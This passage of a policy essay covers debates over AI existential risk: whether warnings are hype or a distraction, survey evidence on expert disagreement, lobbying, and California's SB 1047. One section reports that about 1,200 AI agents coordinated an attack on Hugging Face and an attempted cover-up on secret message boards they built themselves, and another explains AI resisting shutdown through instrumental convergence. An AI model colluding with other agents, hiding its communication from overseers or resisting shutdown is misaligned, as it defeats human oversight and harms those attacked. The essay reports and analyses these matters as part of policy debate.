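The warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to choose a message that makes legislators want to ban its product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the more defensible claim that warnings can double as a sales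 pitch, which they can do even if they are sincere.

### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

The distraction claim was already common in 2023. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender (2023) wanted regulators to rely on research into real harms rather than "glorified press releases about existential risks". A month later, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) explained how the distraction might work inside a government, where officials could in theory deal with both kinds of risk but have limited time, money and political capital.

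O'Shaughnessy's first example was the set of voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they required little of products already on the market. His second was Altman's testimony to Congress, in which Altman proposed licences for future systems, "not for what these models are capable of today", and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also worried that once officials treated AI as a security problem, they would make decisions about it in places like the National Security Council, where civil rights groups are not represented.

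Emily Bender's complaint about who counts as an expert applies to Huang as much as to Geoffrey Hinton, because Huang's place in the industry also gets him heard as an expert on the danger. In his essay for Prospect, Philip Ball describes Hinton telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", to which the presenter could only say "Wow". Ball thinks journalists should have asked more about where such numbers come from. He also quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would make us lose sight of who holds power now.

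Altman's testimony is good evidence that an executive can use talk of the future to avoid questions about the present. It's harder to show that present harms got less attention overall as a result. O'Sullivan points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but placed its strongest duties on the makers of very large models. Nobody knows whether Biden would have done more about discrimination if he had been less worried about future systems. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he removed both parts. Neither cause gained from the other's defeat, which suggests that they aren't mainly rivals.

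### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

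The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a different topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later studies, participants also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

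The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In all groups of the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

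In the second study, however, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a true drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

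The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a person who starts to fear extinction stops caring about biased software. But participants read a few headlines and answered immediately, whereas real news coverage goes on for years. They could also rate every risk highly, while a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money for grants. And because the experiments surveyed the public, they don't show how legislators or editors, the people O'Shaughnessy was worried about, divide their time.

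*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still treats the distraction claim as contested. It takes the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in campaign communications, studied how to get the public involved. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction would not distract the public for long, and safety advocates would have a practical reason to discuss the harms that their critics care about. However, the paper came out ten months before Coxon's resignation, and the reaction to his posts was much stronger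 than its findings would suggest.

### How Washington used GPT-5

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a rough test of who gains when fear of superintelligence fades. Altman had said the model felt like "a PhD-level expert" in every topic. It set records on some tests, but it had technical bugs at launch, and OpenAI abruptly withdrew its older models. According to Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get one of them back.

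On 9 August David Sacks, then still at the White House, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". The people he criticised had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become godlike. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different specialities. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument with approval. Sacks did not deny that AI was improving, and he conceded that the situation "could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

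His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The sceptics also used the word "distraction", but Krishnan was a technology investor in an administration that wanted fewer rules for AI.

Sacks had a fair argument against one scenario. If no company is far ahead, no single model is about to take over the world by itself. But several companies with equally strong models can each build something dangerous, and close competition may make them less careful. Krishnan's claim was much weaker, because a disappointing product cannot prove that AGI is far away. Branding also contributed to the disappointment. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to an earlier model, o3, and avoided the bad headlines. It predicted that politicians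 would feel less urgency after the launch.

The journalist Garrison Lovely then interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety for MIT Technology Review. In the opening part, republished as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than before, but none of the best-known people had given up on AI safety. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the case for safety "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought AGI would be a huge problem even if it were 30 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

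Marcus, who had been right about GPT-5, agreed with Toner on what to do. He wrote in March 2026 that even 10 or 20 years would not be much time to make AI safe. So Sacks and Krishnan could use the sceptics' forecast only by ignoring what Marcus, its best-known author, concluded from it.

Lovely noticed that the setback for safety advocates did little to help critics of present harms, who also thought that people exaggerated the speed of AI progress. It helped the accelerationists, who wanted fewer rules of any kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was warning in January 2026 that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. This also counts against the claim that worry about superintelligence distracts politicians from bias and surveillance. If that worry had kept them from acting, they should have been free to act once it faded in Washington, but the administration showed no sign of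 wanting to.

### What the sceptics want from the law

The sceptics explain the Hugging Face attack much as an industry opponent might, but they want something very different. *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of an essay Gebru and Bender wrote for MIT Technology Review in September 2026, argues that the hacking incidents resulted from poor security. In their view, talk of a "runaway model" shifts blame from the company to its product. Seymour, like Cal Newport, blames the conditions of OpenAI's test and concludes that the programs did what their makers had set them up to do.

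His conclusion is too simple. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that some 1,200 agents coordinated the attack and an attempted cover-up on secret message boards they had built for themselves. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do that. But Gebru, Bender and Seymour are right that people made the decisions that let it happen, and a company can both be negligent and lose control of its system.

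Huang also blames bad engineering, and he thinks existing law gives companies enough reason to fix it. Timnit Gebru wants existing law to apply too, but she thinks the companies are escaping it. In an interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she said that companies market faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable. A large court judgment against OpenAI would support her argument, but Huang could also cite it as proof that no new law was needed.

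O'Sullivan's demands have no such overlap with the industry's. He wants workers to have a say in the software that manages them, and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over facial recognition and predictive policing. Public bodies or cooperatives would own some of the most important computing power. Developers would have to show that a system is safe before deploying it, and international agreements would limit the most dangerous research. He says none of this depends on whether superintelligence arrives. The last two demands are close to what many safety advocates want and go well beyond California's SB 53.

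Ben Green of the University of Michigan also makes a case that doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) argues that hype is harmful because it helps the industry gather power and money and spread AI everywhere without democratic control, whether or not the claims are accurate. He therefore thinks that teaching the public what AI can really do is the wrong remedy, and that critics should build movements that challenge the companies' legitimacy. A sceptic who reasons like Green need not change his politics because of the Riemann proof, but one who opposed the industry only because its products didn't work would have to reconsider.

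Salvaggio wants sceptics to take part in safety policy instead of opposing it from outside. He has sat in policy discussions where people apologised before voicing a doubt. He thinks belief in AGI is one of its biggest dangers, because people who expect superhuman machines soon will trust today's brittle ones too much. He says the discussions leave out examples like the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design got ahead of its safety and led to changes in how manufacturers built cars. His doubts about AI's progress have held up poorly since October 2025, but his advice is still useful, because a test for dangerous abilities won't detect a hospital's reliance on a mediocre model.

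### Allies or borrowers?

Sceptics and safety advocates have sometimes signed the same document. Marcus signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, but other sceptics criticised it. Within days, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper objected to the letter's focus on imagined future systems and called for rules on transparency and exploitative labour practices.

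Bills that the industry wants have brought its critics closer together. In May 2025 more than a hundred organisations, including the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown's law school and the Alphabet Workers Union, signed a joint letter against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The signatories were mostly critics of AI's present harms, not people who think AI doesn't work. Safety groups such as Encode also campaigned against the freeze. It would have overridden state rules on both discrimination and catastrophe, so the two groups could oppose it without agreeing on how states should regulate AI.

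The press still tends to present safety advocates and hype sceptics as opponents. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo paired essays by the safety advocate Nate Soares and the technology critic Paris Marx. Marx's essay, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, compared the feared takeover to a science fiction film. The political left was also divided that month. The Nation called for fear and aggressive regulation, while Jacobin called the fear a sales pitch.

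Industry opponents of AI safety policy borrow arguments from hype sceptics more than sceptics borrow from them. Krishnan took up the sceptics' charge that warnings about AI are a distraction, and Huang the charge that they are marketing, but neither adopted the demands that sceptics attach to those charges. The two groups fall short of a coalition, in which each side would expect something in return. The sceptics' arguments can still help to defeat a safety rule, because a legislator who hears only that the danger is hype has no reason to ask what the speaker would regulate instead.

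On 29 September 2026 Trump announced voluntary safety standards at the White House, with Huang, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg beside him despite their quarrel over a slowdown. In the interview published two days later, Gebru dismissed the industry's self-regulation as regulatory capture.

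## Do interests explain why experts disagree?

Jensen Huang thinks fear of AI helps to sell products, while safety advocates suspect that his reassurances help Nvidia sell chips. Financial or professional interest is one common explanation for why some experts do not believe that AI threatens catastrophe. Another is that they have never encountered the best arguments for the danger. A third possibility is that they know the arguments and have nothing to gain either way, but read the evidence differently.

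Researchers can test each explanation. If interests matter most, people who work for AI companies should be calmer than university researchers with similar training. If unfamiliarity matters most, people should grow more worried as they learn the arguments. If the disagreement is about the evidence, well-informed people should still disagree after long discussion. More than one explanation may apply to the same person.

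### A survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the dispute. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from 42 interviews in which AI experts had explained their objections to arguments about AI risk.

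The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk. Field linked two beliefs as long as their correlation reached 0.25, so the clusters are loose and many people must have held a mixture of beliefs from both.

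The average agreement in each group was as follows:

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
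| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

These figures offer little evidence that interests explain the disagreement. People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but academics had more confidence in the off switch and thought AGI was further away. A commercial motive should show most clearly in agreement that safety work wastes time, yet the industry group agreed with that statement least of all.

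The groups are also tiny, probably 14 people from industry and 7 or 8 from AI safety. Field reports that they made up 16.3% and 9.3% of the sample, which would be about 18 and 10 people out of 111. But no whole numbers out of 111 give exactly those percentages, whereas 14 and 8 out of 86 do. The averages in the table fit groups of 14 and 7. Only 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire, so the others had probably dropped out before they described their work. In a group of 14, one person switching from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would lower the average by 0.29 points, nearly the whole gap between industry and academia on whether the risks are overstated.

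The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too wide to be due to chance, even with only seven people. But Field recruited most of them through the Cambridge AI safety fellowship that funded the survey, and people apply for such a fellowship because they already think the danger is serious.

Overall, 43% of the sample agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, so an expert who thinks the risks are overstated may still want somebody to work on them.

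### Does unfamiliarity make people calm?

Field favours unfamiliarity as an explanation, and the main evidence for it concerns technical terms such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to win at chess will both do better if they keep running and gain more computing power. Either could therefore resist a shutdown, even though nobody programmed it to fear death. This is the standard answer to Marc Andreessen's argument that AI lacks the drives evolution gave to living things. People who see AI as a tool doubt that real systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly, and this answer does not establish that they will.

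Field reports in the summary that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

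Ignorance may well make people calm, but the causation can also run the other way, because someone who considers the subject science fiction has little reason to read its technical literature. Something else may also cause both, since a student who befriends people who fear AI will probably pick up their worries along with their vocabulary. The safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms because of their jobs, would also produce some correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

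A small experiment within the survey could have helped distinguish these possibilities. Software assigned each participant one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Because the assignment was random, a clear difference afterwards would have shown that the reading caused it. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. With about 22 readers per passage and less than five minutes' reading, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, so it neither confirms nor refutes Field's explanation.

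People can also grasp an idea without knowing its name. Few of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI.

Sceptics can make the same argument in reverse. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so their alarm may come from ignorance of how AI works. Many AI researchers believe something similar about the public. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research.

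### A catalogue of objections

The suspicion that sceptics haven't done the reading predates Field's survey. In 2021 Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, listed several kinds of sceptic. Some know little about AI, and some are AI researchers with the wrong expertise, much as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. Others are professional sceptics, have not read the literature, or have met only weak versions of the arguments. The last kind has a conflict of interest, which Yampolskiy takes to include careers, prestige and research funding as well as share options.

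He also sorted the sceptics' objections into six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far off; something else is more important |
| Technical | Superintelligence is impossible; AI can be just a tool; we can always turn it off |
| AI safety | Nobody can do useful safety research today |
| Ethical | A superintelligence would be benevolent; let the smarter beings win |
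| Bias | Most AI researchers are not worried; safety work slows down research |
| Miscellaneous | The problem will be easy to solve; regulation will prevent it |

The list still works well as an index. Cal Newport's doubt that anyone can build a superintelligent machine belongs under technical objections, and Timnit Gebru's insistence on present harms belongs under priorities.

Yampolskiy's diagnosis is one-sided because he is committed to the opposing view. According to Field, he puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. He calls people who identify as sceptics smart and ethical, but each kind of sceptic on his list has some defect, and the list leaves out people who have read the literature, have no stake in the outcome and still disagree. He also counts "most AI researchers are not worried" as a biased objection, although it is a factual claim that a survey can test.

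Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, went further and sorted objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". One heading, "Crux of Time Illusion", labels the objection a mistake before the reader has seen it. They declined, however, to judge whether individual sceptics have hidden motives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* is a better model because it sets out the critics' arguments systematically before evaluating them.

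The people Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer include Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who thought there was a 90% chance that things would go well by default. He knows the literature, and his profession gives him no reason to play down the danger, so neither ignorance nor self-interest plausibly explains his relative optimism.

### What larger surveys found

In October 2023, Grace and her colleagues surveyed a much larger group than Field had, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. They asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. Highly cited researchers also gave similar answers to the whole group. Among those with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, compared with 58% of all participants.

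This survey is the best evidence against the simple theory that experts' views follow their interests, though it has gaps. Industry researchers were less likely to respond, and the industry category combines engineers at companies that warn of catastrophe with engineers at companies that dismiss it. The survey was also anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what a chief executive with billions at stake will say in public.

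People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, while those who had thought little about them gave 5%. That fits the unfamiliarity explanation, but Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about the subject because it already worries them.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam, 2025) describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5% who named hype. A further 4% mentioned the alignment and control of AI, and 11% mentioned malicious use. These results are compatible with the earlier survey, which measured something different. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The results on interest also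 match those of the earlier survey, with about the same share of researchers in industry and academia naming existential risk.

Survey answers about AI risk vary much more with who is surveyed and how catastrophe is defined than with who employs the experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, with a loss of over $100 billion enough to count as one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average 50.5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment before the event began. The average among the researchers surveyed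 in 2023 was 16.2%, which was well above the median because a minority gave very high answers.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the same suspicion about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on AI safety.

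Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the worry that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part, but a weaker answer to Dietterich, because a leading question affects everyone who reads it. In an earlier study of the public, the wording of the question changed estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million.

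Building AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting it. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI had solved several such problems by the end of 2026.

### Informed people who still disagree

*Why They Disagree* (2025) compares arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It finds that the two sides differ mainly over what AI will do, how it might cause harm, and what intelligence and control are, and much less over moral values. An earlier project brought small groups of opposing experts together for months of structured discussion, but their views barely converged.

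The participants in that project had discussed the issue for months, so they almost certainly knew each other's arguments. Self-interest is harder to rule out than ignorance, since people can resist a good argument for years if their careers depend on doing so. But the evidence about AI also leaves room for honest disagreement. Huang and Dario Amodei accept much the same facts about the attack on Hugging Face but draw different lessons from it. Either man could hold his view without being ignorant or corrupt, because the attack is not enough to determine how stronger systems will behave.

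### How much should an interested speaker's word count?

Most listeners can't assess the technical claims themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the speaker. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and then an executive denies it. If the danger were not real, he would deny it with probability 0.95. If it were real, he would still deny it with probability 0.8, because admitting it would cost him a fortune.

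In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the executive would deny it in 80 of those. It would not be real in the other 900, and he would deny it in 855. The danger is therefore real in 80 of his 935 denials. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.935 ≈ 8.6%

The executive's denial should lower the listener's estimate only slightly, from 10% to 8.6%, because the executive is almost as likely to deny a real danger as a false one. A denial from a politicised sceptic, in Seth Baum's sense, who would deny the danger whether or not it was real, should not change the estimate. A denial from an independent expert who would deny a false danger with probability 0.9 and a real one with probability 0.3 should lower the estimate from 10% to 3.6%.

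If the same executive said the danger was real, that would be much stronger evidence. He would say so with probability 0.2 if it was real and 0.05 if it wasn't, so his admission should raise the listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 31%.

The same reasoning applies to people whose careers depend on the danger, such as the head of a charity that exists to prevent AI catastrophe. If she would warn of a real danger with probability 0.95 and of a false one with probability 0.8, her warning should raise the estimated probability that the danger is real only from 10% to 11.7%. If she announced that the danger was not real, the estimate should fall from 10% to 2.7%.

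These probabilities are invented, and they are hard to choose for real speakers. Amodei's warnings look like admissions against interest if they invite regulation, but like advertising if they attract investors. Jacob Coxon is an easier case. He resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

It is also a mistake to treat each executive's denial of the danger as independent evidence. Ten denials counted that way would lower a listener's estimate from 10% to about 2%. But executives in one industry share interests, advisers and sources of information, so the tenth denial adds very little evidence beyond the first.

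### Why a motive never refutes an argument

This kind of discounting makes sense only when the listener relies on the speaker's word. When someone gives an argument, other people can examine the reasons, which are equally good or bad whoever offers them. Huang was right that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk did not come from research, regardless of Nvidia's share price. Huang's case for liability law has a weakness, regardless of his wealth, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

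People often have an interest in saying true things. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. A motive is not enough to refute a claim. If it were, Huang's claim that AI poses no danger of catastrophe and the charity head's claim that it does would both be false, but one of them must be true.

A motive is still a good reason to look for what a speaker has left out, since someone with a stake in the outcome can mislead by mentioning only the convenient facts. Motive matters most when outsiders cannot check the facts. Anyone can examine Huang's argument that existing laws are sufficient, but when a company reports that its unreleased model passed its own safety tests, the public has only the company's word. If outside evaluators had full access to the model, the public would have to take much less on trust.

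## How does lobbying change a bill?

AI companies know far more about the technology than the officials who write rules for it. Lobbyists can use that gap, among other methods, to influence a law. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

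### The channels of influence

The interviewees looked at a list of ways to influence policy and picked those that mattered most for AI. Six came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What a company puts in | What the official receives | What can come out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Workshops, slogans, its own voluntary standards | A view of which risks matter and which remedies are realistic | A bill about other risks, or one that copies existing company practice |
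| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists, private meetings, dinners | Objections to particular clauses | An exemption or a weaker duty |
| Academic capture | 10 | Grants, computing power, advisory posts | Advice from researchers with ties to industry | Rules that fit the industry's view of the problem |
| Information management | 9 | Success stories, and silence about training data or faults | An incomplete picture of the technology | Rules that miss a problem |
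| Status | 7 | Famous executives and engineers | Advice that seems more expert than anyone else's | Deference to the industry |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, jointly hosted events | Friendlier news coverage | Less public pressure for a rule |

The counts measure how many interviews a channel came up in, not how well it works. Agenda-setting probably ranked first because it happens before anyone has drafted a clause. For instance, companies tell officials that America must avoid regulation to beat China, or publish their own safety policies, which legislators then use as a starting point. They also like to move the discussion to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics.

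Advocacy is the most familiar kind of lobbying. One interviewee said that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations add to the pressure by making it seem that a whole industry agrees. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Academic capture is harder to recognise. Casper and colleagues report that most computer science professors have at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. But a company doesn't have to pay researchers to change their minds. As the same former staffer pointed out, it can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". These researchers are sincere, but officials hear from them more often than from equally sincere researchers who have no funding.

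Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel, which would be a surprising answer after the election spending of 2026. Several described the "revolving door" between government and industry. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, and Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. That may be a coincidence, but a former aide can provide that kind of access.

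Most interviewees feared that lobbying would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed George Stigler's worry that big companies use regulation to keep out competitors, and one of them dismissed it, arguing that training runs costing billions of dollars keep competitors out anyway. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues use "capture" only when industry influence leads to a result that harms the public interest, so the term does not cover a company that persuades a legislator to fix a badly written clause.

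### Money and access

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Senior members of the European Commission registered 77% of their meetings on AI that year with the industry. TechNet, an American trade association, spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI.

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to its disclosures. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but that covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and child safety. AI companies, executives and investors put much more into the 2026 elections, more than $180 million. Spending is also a poor measure of influence, because a few meetings about a bill's definitions can save a company more money than a large advertising campaign.

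### What companies put in writing

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule or a request for information and let anyone respond. In theory, companies could use their responses to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI. They removed duplicates, supplementary material and anything shorter than two pages, then used a language model to find the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

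Businesses cited less evidence than every other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms, which suggests that firms describe their experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. Commenters of all kinds commonly cited their own work, but 38 organisations, including companies, civil society groups and universities, accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

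Tran and colleagues conclude that the industry probably does not capture regulators through public comments alone. They add that companies cite few sources in their comments, which is inconsistent with their calls for "evidence-based" policy. The criticism is fair, but a comment with few citations can still be informative. For example, a company can describe its own unpublished tests, which may be what the agency lacks. The study also cannot show whether the comments changed anything, since many of the proposals never became rules.

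The best evidence that lobbying changed a law is a dated request followed by a matching change in the text. Even then, the legislator who made the change may have already wanted it, or may have made it to win over other legislators. California's SB 1047 is unusually well documented.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The text that both houses passed in August, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also covered models made by spending more than $10 million to fine-tune, or further train, an existing one.

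Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes an AI committed with little supervision, as well as comparable disasters. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

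An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

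The bill had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 and lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents. Individual companies became more vocal over the summer. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill. XM's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* reports that Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and that Meta thought the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI.

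OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter and said it preferred federal regulation. Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticise a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Opponents also included people with no company to protect, such as Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee.

### Were the objections accurate?

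Y Combinator promoted the false idea that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate how someone might misuse their product. Early drafts of the bill did require developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be untrue. A developer could therefore have been prosecuted for lying about its precautions, but not for an honest mistake. Some critics more reasonably worried that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision.

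At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" from developers, and its text specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Other opponents said that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech were right to call such proof virtually impossible, but the bill did not require it.

The objection about open models had more substance. A company that releases an open model lets anyone download and alter it, and cannot switch off other people's copies afterwards. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would therefore kill open-source AI. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers would only have to be able to shut down models they controlled. But the same analysis defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model", without limiting this to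 models under the developer's control. It included that limit only for copies and modified versions. Li's reading was therefore defensible until August, when the legislature added the missing limit.

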